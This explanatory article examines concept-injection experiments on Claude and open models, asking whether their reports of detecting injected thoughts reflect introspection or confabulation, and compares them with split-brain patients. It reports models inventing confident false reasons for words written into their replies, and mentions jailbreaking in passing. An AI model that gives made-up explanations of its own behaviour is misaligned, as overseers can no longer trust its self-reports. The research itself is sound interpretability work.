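# Injected thoughts in language models: does a yes-or-no report show introspection or confabulation?

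## What an injected thought is and how the yes-or-no answer is scored

In concept injection, a researcher finds the pattern of activity inside a language model that goes with some concept, such as bread, and adds that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. The added pattern is the "injected thought". The researcher then asks the model whether it detects a thought that someone has put there. Some models answer yes on a fraction of these trials and almost never when the researcher has added nothing. Researchers disagree about whether that yes is introspection, a report that starts from the model's own internal state, or confabulation, a sincere-sounding account that doesn't depend on access to that state.

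Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic devised the test and first put it online in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran it on nine Claude models. Other groups have since rebuilt it for models whose weights anyone can download, mostly keeping his wording and procedure.

### How a model gets from text to the next token

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text so far into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google that much of this research uses, has 62 layers and a vector of 5,376 numbers at each token position.

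Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the now standard name for this running sum, the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. A researcher can add a vector to the stream in the same way.

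Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward part (called an MLP in the papers), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and samples one token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

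To avoid repeating earlier computation at each step, the model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every position at every layer. Attention at a later position compares a query vector with the stored keys and retrieves the values whose keys match. Positions can't use information from later ones. What the model computed while reading a question therefore remains available while it answers, even if none of it appears in the text. But when the model picks the first token of its answer, it has no earlier answer text to read.

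### A vector for "bread"

To make a concept vector for bread, Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about bread." and records its activations at the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, just before the reply would begin. He then subtracts the average of the same recordings for 100 baseline words, such as "desks" and "laughter". This should remove whatever is common to all "Tell me about..." requests and leave what is particular to bread. His main experiments use 50 such vectors, for words such as "dust" and "satellites".

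Lindsey notes that the model is about to talk about bread at that token, so the vector may represent a readiness to say "bread" as much as a thought of bread. He also acknowledges that a concept vector may have meanings for the model other than the intended one.

Injection is then a single addition at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream vector at some position, v is the concept vector, α is the injection strength and h′ is the vector the later layers receive. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had three. If the recording for bread is (3, 9, 2) and the average over the baseline words is (3, 4, 4), then v = (0, 5, −2). If h = (6, 1, 5) during the trial and α = 2, then h′ = (6, 1, 5) + 2(0, 5, −2) = (6, 11, 1). The first number doesn't change because bread matches the baseline average there, while the second rises by 10 and the third falls by 4.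 Every later layer at that position then uses the altered vector, and attention can carry the change to later positions.

The vectors used in real experiments are large. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar and colleagues, reports an average vector length of 4,664 in Gemma3-27B. The experimenters usually multiply the vectors by 4 and add them at layer 37. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and had most success with 2 and 4. The same strength α can add vectors of very different sizes. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that the raw vectors grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41 of Gemma-3-27B, so the same α adds a far bigger vector late in the model than early. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids this by shrinking v to length 1 and then scaling it to the length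 of the activation that receives it. An α of 1 in that study adds a vector as long as the original activation, so it is not equivalent to an α of 1 in Lindsey's experiments.

### What happens in a trial

The conversation opens with a message from someone who claims to be an interpretability researcher with access to the model's internals. This person says they can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's mind and will do so on 50% of trials, with the rest serving as controls. The experimenter fills in "Ok." as the model's reply, then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

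On an injection trial, Lindsey starts adding the vector at the line break just before the words "Trial 1" and continues through the model's whole reply. The model therefore processes the explanation before the injection starts, but processes the question and generates its answer while the vector is being added. Most later studies do the same.

Keeping the injection on during the reply makes it much easier for the model to name the injected concept than to detect that a thought was injected. Adding a concept vector while a model writes tends to make it write about that concept, whatever the topic, and engineers use this technique, called activation steering, for that purpose. If the injected concept is bread, a model that has already written "Yes, the thought is about" will tend to write "bread" next, whether or not it has detected anything about its own state. The vector has no such obvious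 way to produce the "yes", since nothing in it relates to having been injected.

Some experimenters deal with this by stopping the injection early. In one experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) stop it at the last token of the question, so the model writes its reply unsteered. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stop it before the question is asked. They inject a vector into the middle third of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processes a prewritten opening exchange, then remove the vector and ask about injection. By then, the only remaining trace of the concept is in the keys and values stored from that exchange. A yes therefore cannot come from ongoing steering, or from the model reading its own steered words, since it has not written any.

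The image study uses a more rigid reply format. Each trial pairs a picture with the warning about injected thoughts, and the model fills in three fields: the main object it sees, yes or no for an injected thought, and one word for the thought's content. A model shown a laptop while "airplane" is injected should answer "laptop", "yes" and "airplane". Separate fields keep apart three claims that free text tends to blend, making it easier to spot when the model mistakenly reports the airplane as something in the picture.

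### Scoring the reply

Most studies let the model answer in free text, and there are too many replies for people to read. Lederman and Mahowald, for example, ran more than 61,000 injection trials on one model. A second language model therefore acts as judge, sorting the replies according to written instructions. Its verdicts give four measures, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* defines as follows.

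| Measure | Trials it covers | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Injection trials | Claim an injected thought, whatever it names |
| False positive rate | Control trials | Make the same claim when there is nothing to detect |
| Joint rate | Injection trials | Claim an injected thought and name the right concept |
| Forced identification rate | Injection trials in which the experimenter has already written the yes | Name the right concept |

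For forced identification, the experimenter begins the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and lets the model continue. This measure separates the model's ability to name the concept from its willingness to claim a detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls the joint rate the "introspection rate", but "joint rate" is a safer label because it doesn't presume that the model is introspecting.

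A detection rate can only be interpreted alongside the false positive rate. A model that says yes on 40% of injection trials and 40% of control trials has detected nothing. Lindsey saw no false positives in 100 control trials with the production Claude models, and Lederman and Mahowald saw none in 30 with Qwen and none in 50 with Llama. These samples are small. By the usual rule of thumb, zero false positives in 30 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. The result can also depend on seemingly minor details of the prompt. Macar and colleagues found no false positives with trials numbered 1 to 10, but announcing "Trial 30" to Gemma3-27B reliably made it claim to detect apples.

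Lindsey's judge, Claude Sonnet 4, counts a reply as a success only if it is coherent, claims a detection and names the right concept, with the claim coming before the concept word or together with it. In one reply, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", broke off, and then said it had detected amphitheaters. This reply fails because by then the model could have worked out the answer from its own text. A reply that opens with the concept word fails for the same reason. A reply also fails if it mentions the concept without claiming a detection, as when an injection of "ocean" produced "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." By Lindsey's standard, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength.

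Strong injections produce a lot of gibberish, and research groups handle it differently. The judge in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (GPT-4.1-mini) marks an incoherent reply as a non-detection, so the reply still counts toward the total and lowers the detection rate. Lederman and Mahowald first have their judge, Claude 3 Haiku, filter out garbled and off-topic replies, and compute detection rates only over the rest. For Llama, they kept strengths at which as few as 5% of replies at some layers were coherent, so a rate can be based on a small share of the replies. Both choices are defensible, but a 30% detection rate means something different under each rule, so comparing rates within a study is much safer than comparing them between studies.

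### Two ways for a report to be made up

The word "confabulation" here combines two separate questions, whether the model fabricates the yes and whether it fabricates the description that follows.

If a model says yes on many injection trials and on no control trials, then the injection caused the yes. Both sides of the dispute can accept this. Calling the yes fabricated means claiming that the injection produced the word without the model having registered anything about its own state, for example by making "yes" a more likely answer to any question. Control trials cannot rule this out, because they contain no injection that could make "yes" more likely.

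The description includes the name of the concept and commentary on it. When Lindsey injected a vector derived from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 related the thought to loudness or shouting, and described it as "overly intense" and standing out unnaturally. Lindsey claims only the detection and the naming as verified. He says the rest may be embellishment that the prompt encouraged, and he had no way to check it in his experiment.

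A model can name an injected thought without detecting it, or detect it without being able to name it, and the scoring does not always capture the difference. Suppose the bread vector makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The model says yes, and because the vector is still active, its next content word is "bread". The judge records a success on the joint measure, although the model used no self-knowledge. Now suppose the model detects that something is off but can't tell what, and guesses "apple". The judge records a failure on the joint measure, although the model was right about the most important part, that something was off. The joint rate is therefore weaker evidence for or against introspection than it seems.

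Lindsey argues that the yes is sometimes introspective, in a limited and unreliable way, because the model recognises the injected state internally before writing anything about it. The opposing view is that the yes is fabricated: the injection produces it as a side effect, and the model adds a plausible story. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) supports this view for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in which a general shift towards affirmative answers accounts for the entire rise in "Yes". Lederman and Mahowald argue that the detection is real but the content is invented. The models they tested can tell that something unusual has happened but not what it was, and when they name the concept correctly, it is because of the steering. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models are only sensitive to anomalies, since four open models often gave the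 same report when an unusual prompt, with no injection, had pushed them towards a concept.

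## The case that an answer settled before any output is introspective

Lindsey's argument that a yes can be introspective depends on how early the model gives it. In the trial with the capital-letters vector, Claude Opus 4.1 began its reply, as VentureBeat quotes it, "I notice what appears to be an injected thought". Without the injection, its reply to the same question began "I don't detect any injected thought". The two replies differ from the second word, before the model has written anything about loudness.

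Spelled out, the argument has six steps:

1. The model reads the same text on injection and control trials, but it claims a detection on some injection trials and on no control trials.
2. It makes the claim in the first words of its reply, before it names the concept.
3. At that point it has written nothing from which it could work out that a researcher had changed its activations.
4. The difference between the answers must therefore come from the model's internal state, and not from reading its own output.
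5. A concept vector stands for a concept, and nothing in it obviously favours the word "yes". To get from the vector to a yes, the model must have registered something about its own state.
6. The yes is therefore an introspective report.

If the replies really do open with the claim, there is little reason to dispute that the difference comes from internal state. The further idea that a yes requires the model to register something about its state is an inference about what happens between the injection and the answer, and no transcript can settle it.

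### Whether the model has anything to read

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a plain-language account of Lindsey's work, contrasts that work with Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic released this version of Claude in 2024 after strengthening its internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model talked about the bridge whatever users asked, and seemed unaware of this until it had mentioned the bridge several times. Transformer's news article *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* describes a user who asked the model for an apple pie recipe that didn't mention the bridge. A few steps in, the model wrote that the bridge would come into view after 30 minutes of baking, then broke off with "Whoops, let me start over".

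Anyone reading that recipe could have noticed the same mistake. In an injection trial, a reader of the conversation up to the question would see no sign of an injection, because the model's only contribution so far is the prewritten "Ok." The reader could only guess, based on the announced injection rate of 50%.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which would undermine the argument. A model with a bread vector active might start writing about bread, read what it had written and conclude that someone had injected bread. Lederman and Mahowald prevent this by ending the question with a command that turns written reasoning off. Lindsey's test likewise requires the model to do the work within a single forward pass (one run through the layers to produce one token), which he told VentureBeat makes the experiments somewhat harder for the model.

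The replies that Lindsey counts as successes do not all fit the argument equally well. With "poetry" injected, Opus 4.1 began by saying that it did detect something like an injected thought, and only in the next paragraph moved from language in general to poetry. With "dust" injected, it began "I notice something unusual", named dust in the same sentence, and wrote "So yes" at the end. The judge's instructions also accept "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the concept. In such a reply the detection and the concept appear together, so it could reflect only a pull towards the word. The 20% success rate includes replies of all these kinds.

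Even when a reply opens cleanly, its early words can shape the rest, because the model chooses its words one at a time. Once it has written "I notice", "something unusual" is a natural continuation whether or not anyone injected anything. The timing argument therefore covers only the word at which the injection reply first differs from the control reply. In *Latent Introspection*, that word is the whole verdict. The experimenters tell the model to open with "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no", write "The answer is" themselves, and let the model supply the next word. They have already removed the vector by then, so this timing condition is stricter than Lindsey's.

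### How often Claude succeeds

Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and injection strength, with layers spaced roughly evenly through the model. He drew the concepts at random from his list of 50 words and sampled 100 tokens of each reply. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best combination of layer and strength. Opus 4.1's success rate peaked about two thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey recorded each concept vector at the same layer where he injected it, so the peak may reflect where the model represents concepts most clearly as well as where it can best detect an injection.

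Most trials fail even at the best strength and layer, and the type of failure depends on both. At low strengths, the model usually reports detecting nothing. At high strengths, the concept dominates the response, as when an injection of "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At layers after the best one, the model sometimes mentions the concept without reporting a detection, or reports a detection only after mentioning the concept.

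This last pattern gives the argument some support. A late injection leaves few layers to process the vector before the model picks a word, but the concept still gets into the text. If the vector produced "yes" as directly as it produces "vegetables", late injections should also produce early claims of detection. The "yes" therefore seems to need some additional processing, although that processing need not be about the model's own state.

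Lindsey compared five categories of concept, with 50 examples of each, at the best layer and a strength of 2. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", and had some success with concrete nouns, verbs, countries and famous people. The comparison is rough, since multiplying every vector by 2 doesn't make them equally long. Lindsey suggests that the detection mechanism may respond only to activity along certain directions, not to every departure from normal. Random vectors, which stand for no particular concept, also lead the model to answer yes on some trials, but less often and only when they are larger.

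The 20% figure is imprecise, since ten successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. Choosing the best result from many combinations of layer and strength also tends to exaggerate the rate, because the best result is partly due to luck. But a separate run of 50 trials with a slightly different prompt gave 18%, so luck probably doesn't account for much of the 20%.

It is less clear whether more capable models introspect better. Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the ability may grow as models improve. But two closely related models are weak evidence for a trend, and among the other Claude models success did not closely follow capability. Lindsey himself told Transformer that "there's not a clear trend line".

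Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so his detection rates are for models from 2025 and earlier. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported a partial rerun on Sonnet 4.5. The experimenters wrote the claim of detection into the model's reply and let the model name the thought. With nothing injected, its most likely answer was "elephant". When they injected a concept into the user's message, using vectors built to capture what the model is ready to put into words, the model named that concept on most trials. Injecting "lightning" made the model say "lightning" when it had to name the thought, but not earlier in the reply, so the vector was not simply making it say the word at every opportunity. Because the experimenters wrote the claim of detection, this experiment gives no detection rate for Sonnet 4.5.

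### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey sets four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective. A yes that starts from internal state does not automatically meet them.

The description has to be accurate. Models often fail to meet this requirement, for example by claiming knowledge they don't have or misdescribing how they did a calculation.

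**Grounding** requires that the description depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it may say so only because it learned to in training, without inspecting anything. Concept injection is designed to test grounding, since the researcher changes the state and sees whether the report changes.

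The **internality** criterion requires that the state not influence the description through text the model has already written. Suppose a user has jailbroken a model (tricked it into ignoring its safety training), and the model realises this because its earlier replies look odd. Its conclusion may be correct and useful, but it fails this criterion. The timing argument is meant to show that the injection reports meet it.

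The model must have a metacognitive representation, an internal representation of something about its own state, and its description must come from that representation. For example, it must have something closer to a representation of "a thought about love" before or while it reports, not just an active representation of love. Philosophers of consciousness call this kind of second-order representation a higher-order thought.

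Suppose the injection only makes "yes" a more likely answer to any question. On an injection trial, the reply "Yes, I detect an injected thought" would still be true. It would also depend causally on the injection, and that influence would not pass through anything the model had written. The reply would meet the accuracy and internality criteria, and arguably the grounding criterion. Only the metacognitive representation criterion clearly separates this case from introspection, so most of the disagreement over the "yes" is about that criterion.

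Lindsey says that such representations are difficult to demonstrate and that his experiments don't demonstrate them, which he calls an important limitation. His evidence is indirect and comes from the way he words the question.

### Why he asks a yes-or-no question

Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model answers, "I am thinking about love." This answer is accurate and depends on the stimulation. But "I am thinking about" is a natural way to start answering with or without the stimulation, which then makes "love" the next word. The model could therefore finish the sentence without having recognised anything about its state.

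Pushing a model towards "love" doesn't help it choose between "I notice" and "I don't" when it is asked "Do you detect an injected thought?", because neither answer has anything to do with love. Lindsey concludes that a model that answers yes here, and no on control trials, must have represented the fact that it was experiencing the push. It may have registered only that something in the context was unusual, without representing the whole thought. He described this to VentureBeat as "one step of meta", in which the model knows it is thinking about betrayal rather than just repeating the word.

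He also asked the easier questions "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?" without explaining injection to the model. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept significantly more often than the other models. He gives these successes less weight, for the reason the love example shows.

"Must have represented" is too strong, though, because a push towards a concept could produce a yes indirectly. A model inclined to talk about bread might say yes because it could then go on to talk about bread. To test this, Lindsey changed the end of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could talk about bread just as easily after saying no. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, which makes this explanation unlikely. He also found that the injection did not increase Opus 4.1's yes answers to unrelated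 questions.

The results are much less clear when the model isn't told what an injection is. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" It said yes on 20% of trials without an injection and on 42% of 50 trials with one. Only two of those 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept. In one, with "amphitheaters" injected, the model described something like architectural spaces layered within its processing. The injection made a yes more likely, but with so many false positives, the question is a poor way to detect one. The main result seems to be clear largely because the prompt tells the model what to look for.

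### What an observer learns from a yes or a no

Suppose the researcher injects a thought on half the trials, as described in the prompt. An observer sees only the model's answer and wants to know whether the researcher injected anything on that trial.

The observer needs to know how often the model says yes when there is an injection and how often it says yes when there isn't. For the first rate, Lindsey's 20% is a lower bound at the best setting, because it excludes any replies that claimed a detection but named the wrong concept. For the second, Lindsey saw no false positives in 100 control trials, but a model with a small false positive rate could easily produce that result. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%, so about 3% is the highest plausible rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

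With these two figures, 1,000 trials would come out like this:

| | Says yes | Says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| No injection | 15 | 485 | 500 |
| All trials | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Of the 115 trials with a yes, 100 had an injection:

P(injection | yes) = 100 / 115 ≈ 87%

A yes raises the observer's estimate of the probability that a thought was injected from 50% to 87%. The real figure is probably higher, because the calculation uses a low estimate of the detection rate and a high estimate of the false positive rate. If the model never gave false positives, the observer could be certain of an injection after a yes.

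For the trials with a no:

P(injection | no) = 400 / 885 ≈ 45%

A no barely changes the observer's initial estimate of 50%, because a model that misses four injections out of five says no most of the time whether or not there was one. The 20% detection rate favors this conclusion, since a higher rate would make a no more informative. If the model detected 40% of injections, with the same false positive rate, a no would lower the probability of an injection to about 38%, which is still far from showing that there wasn't one.

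These numbers also depend heavily on how common injections are. If a researcher injected a concept on only 1% of trials, 1,000 trials would contain 10 injections, and the model would say yes to two of them. A 3% false positive rate would produce about 30 more yeses among the other 990 trials, so only about 6% of yeses would come from real injections. The true false positive rate may be far below 3%, but 100 control trials are too few to show that. Although they are enough for an experiment with injections on half the trials, someone relying on a model to report rare disturbances would need far more.

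None of this bears on whether a yes is introspective, since a mere push towards the word "yes" could produce exactly the same table.

### What the timing rules out and what it leaves open

When the model makes its claim at the start of the reply, it cannot have worked out that something is wrong by reading what it has written, which is the explanation that fits Golden Gate Claude. Reading its own output was the most obvious way for a model to give a correct report without any access to its own state.

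Lindsey makes a related point with another experiment, in which the model does have text of its own to read. He shows the model a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asks what word comes to mind. He then writes the model's answer for it, say "bread", and asks whether it meant to say that or said it by accident. Opus 4.1 usually says it was an accident. But if he injects the bread vector into the model's activations over the earlier sentence, the model more often says it meant to say "bread". The text is the same in both cases, so the text alone can't explain the change.

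Injecting a different word over the sentence doesn't have the same effect, so the concept has to match the word. Injecting "bread" later, over the question about whether the word was an accident, doesn't have the effect either. The model seems to be comparing the word with something it computed earlier. The most effective layer in this experiment was a little over halfway through the model, rather than two thirds, and Lindsey takes this as a sign that different mechanisms are at work. When the model does accept the word, it sometimes invents a reason for it. In one case Anthropic describes, it claimed to have been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting. So an answer can depend on real internal information even when the explanation that comes with it is made up.

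Timing leaves several other possibilities open. For example, the model might mistake the injected concept for something in the prompt, since the injection also covers the question. As evidence against this, Lindsey injected a concept over an unrelated sentence. When he asked the models to repeat the sentence, they often did so word for word, and when he asked what word they thought of as they read it, they often gave the injected one. All the models did both well above chance. This shows that an injected concept need not overwrite the text, but not how the model treats the concept when it decides whether to say yes.

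The timing of the yes is also little evidence of how the model gets the name right, since the vector is still active when the model writes the name. Lindsey therefore finds the naming unsurprising. He thinks what needs explaining is that the model noticed an injection at all.

To explain this, he suggests that some part of the model may respond when activity along certain directions differs from what is normal in the context. Models never encounter concept injection in training, so such a mechanism would have had to develop for some other purpose. A single layer could detect departures from a fixed baseline, but what counts as normal changes with the prompt, so the real mechanism must be somewhat more complicated. He told VentureBeat that for every result in the paper he knows "some boring linear algebra mechanism" that would let a model produce it. The timing of the answer cannot show whether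 such a mechanism would give the model a representation of its own state or only a signal that happens to lead to a "yes".

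## Split-brain patients and the explanations they invent

Skeptics of a model's account of its own state can point to people who fluently explain their own behaviour without knowing what caused it. The best-known examples are split-brain patients. To treat severe epilepsy that drugs don't control, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In some patients they also cut smaller connecting bundles, but they leave the structures below the cortex intact.

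The operation has few obvious effects. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) call the patients "strangely normal" afterwards, able to hold a conversation and move in a coordinated way. Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at Caltech, wondered what the corpus callosum was for if people could do without it. He began with cats and monkeys, as *A little history goes a long way* recounts. He cut both the fibres connecting the hemispheres and the crossing point of the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. He could then train an animal with one eye covered and test it with the other eye covered.

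With human patients, experimenters get the same separation by choosing where a picture appears. Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* explains that half the fibres of the optic nerve cross to the other side of the brain. As a result, each hemisphere receives what lies on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. The patient looks at a central point while the experimenter flashes a picture to one side, too briefly for the eyes to turn towards it. In an intact brain, the information would then cross the corpus callosum to the other hemisphere, but on the standard account, it stays in the hemisphere that received it in a split-brain patient.

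Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. A split-brain patient can name a picture that appears on the right. When it appears on the left, the patient says there was nothing, yet can pick out the matching object with the left hand. *Split-Brain*, a review by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), describes a patient known as Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. His comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

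### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the most famous of these experiments in 1978. They showed a patient a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, then asked him to use both hands to choose cards that went with what he had seen.

| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Picture it received | Chicken claw | Snow scene |
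| Hand it controls | Right | Left |
| Card that hand chose | Chicken | Shovel |
| Controls speech | Yes | No |

Both cards were sensible matches. The experimenter then asked the patient why he had chosen them. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes his reply as "Oh, that's simple. The chicken claw goes with the chicken". He added that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

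He was right about the chicken, but he made up the reason for the shovel, which his left hand had chosen because of the snow. The snow scene had not reached the hemisphere that controlled his speech. However, both hemispheres could see all the cards, as Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* points out, and the patient could presumably see his left hand pointing at the shovel. He made up a story that connected the claw and the shovel. He could have said "I don't know", as *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* notes, and that would have been accurate.

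Gazzaniga called the system that produces such answers the interpreter. When he and his colleagues showed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere, the patient got up and started walking. Asked why, the patient said "I wanted to get a drink", as *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) retells it. Scientific American's *Our Storytelling Minds* describes a woman who laughed when a pin-up picture appeared to her right hemisphere. She swore she had seen nothing and said she was laughing because the machine in front of her was funny. In another case, a patient whose right hemisphere had just received a picture of a glass of water blamed thirst on dry air.

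Patients usually give these reasons with confidence, according to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), drawing on William Hirstein's work on patients with brain lesions, stresses that people who confabulate believe what they say.

### The same habit in people with intact brains

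Gazzaniga thinks everyone has an interpreter, and that normal communication between the hemispheres hides it. Psychologists have found similar behaviour in people who have not had split-brain surgery.

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that people chose the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. Instead, they talked about differences they thought they saw between the stockings. The effect of position is visible only across many people's choices, and someone explaining their own choice has only that one to go on.

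In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the faces, and then asked people to explain why they had chosen the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, many gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had never made. In later studies, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the choice concerned a moral or political attitude.

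Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who were comparing pairs of AI-written answers. On four trials per person, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by referring to the planet Venus. The replacement described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

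Participants who didn't report a swap may still have registered it. Some never objected to the swap but wrote reasons that fitted their original choice. Nine people didn't report any swaps during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have worked it out later, or they may have half noticed at the time and said nothing. The same uncertainty applies to a model that answers no after an injection.

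### Later doubts about the split-brain findings

In their review, de Haan and his colleagues no longer take for granted the standard view that a split-brain patient has two separate minds, only one of which can talk. The reviewers include researchers from both sides of this debate.

Split-brain patients are good at reporting whether something appeared and where. They can do this for any position in the visual field, responding with either hand or in words, and de Haan and colleagues report that this holds for every patient and every kind of stimulus tested so far. When patients in the early studies said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify or name what was there.

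Yair Pinto and colleagues added another complication in 2017, when they found that the quality of a patient's answers didn't depend on which hand gave them or whether the patient spoke. It should have depended on these if each hemisphere were a separate agent with its own hand. The patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left, and matched pictures to words better when they appeared on the right. So perception seemed to be split while control of the response stayed largely unified.

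Researchers have several explanations for the remaining unity. Information may cross through connections below the cortex that surgeons leave intact, or each hemisphere may have some control over both arms. Patients may also have learned to cue themselves. An eye or face movement too small for an observer to see could signal to one hemisphere where the other had received a picture. In one experiment, researchers flashed a digit on Joe's left and had him guess it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him until he reached the right number. This could be a conversation between two minds, or one person who knows the digit and has trouble saying it. The reviewers conclude that the evidence can't yet settle how many conscious agents a split brain contains.

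The shovel explanation is wrong on any of these views. But the later work weakens the idea that the part of the brain that talks has no information about the picture shown to the other side. It may detect that something appeared on the left without identifying it.

### Who has applied the comparison to language models

Several papers have applied the comparison to AI, mostly to question models' explanations of their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) applies it to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A transformer does much of its work in parallel, and the written steps may be a neat story that hides this, as the interpreter's story hides what happened in the brain. The paper calls the analogy speculative. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* suggests only a "structural analog of confabulation", in which a model asked for an explanation produces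 probable text without access to the causes it describes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) studies a different setup, in which one language model learns to put another's activations into words. Training starts from a third model's summaries of what the model being described would be thinking. The paper compares this with the interpreter and with a theory of the philosopher Peter Carruthers. He holds that people learn their own beliefs and intentions by the same kind of mind-reading they use on others, interpreting behaviour and sensory cues, and that they make the same kinds of mistake.

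*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* argues that, if Gazzaniga is even roughly right, human conscious experience consists partly of the after-the-fact storytelling that people worry about in language models. Lindsey came close to comparing models with split-brain patients when he told *Transformer* that it would be bad if one part of a model's "brain" did something dangerous and "the other part doesn't know that's happening". He was describing a safety risk, though, not explaining his injection results.

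### A forced word and a denied ocean

The closest match to the shovel is Lindsey's prefill experiment, in which he writes a random word as Claude Opus 4.1's reply. When asked about the word, the model usually replies that it was an accident, but it does so less often if he injected the matching concept beforehand.

Lindsey ran this test on 50 random sentence-word pairs, and another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word. He also injected unrelated concepts to test whether any disturbance would make the model accept the word. Finally, he checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had replaced it.

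Another explanation is that the concept of bread is active when the model answers, which makes "bread" seem like a reasonable thing to have said. Injecting the concept late, during the follow-up question, provides evidence against this, because the concept was active then too but didn't have the same effect. The concept has to be active before the word appears, as an intention to say it would be.

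Claude's invented reasons for accepting the word vary in quality. In one of Lindsey's two published examples, the reason was plausible and Claude stated it confidently. In the other, where the word was "bread", Claude seemed to find its own reason bizarre and backed away from it. Lindsey's scoring still counts that reply as accepting the word, so the measure includes some half-hearted acceptances.

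This clearly resembles the shovel case: a researcher causes behaviour by a route hidden from the subject, asks the subject to explain it, and gets a story. But the patient really had chosen the shovel, through his right hemisphere, while Claude hadn't chosen "bread" at all. Claude's claim to have meant the word also depends on its earlier activations, as the control with the late injection shows. Only the reason it adds resembles the patient's explanation about the chicken shed.

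It is less clear how much the model is remembering an intention. A model could check a word by recomputing what it would have said or by consulting what it had already computed. Lindsey describes a spectrum between these, since the model can draw on anything from the raw sentence to a late-layer representation of the planned answer. He suggests that the mechanism is a set of attention heads that compare the word in the reply with the word the earlier activations predicted. These would make the model's answer sensitive to its earlier state without giving it general knowledge of its intentions.

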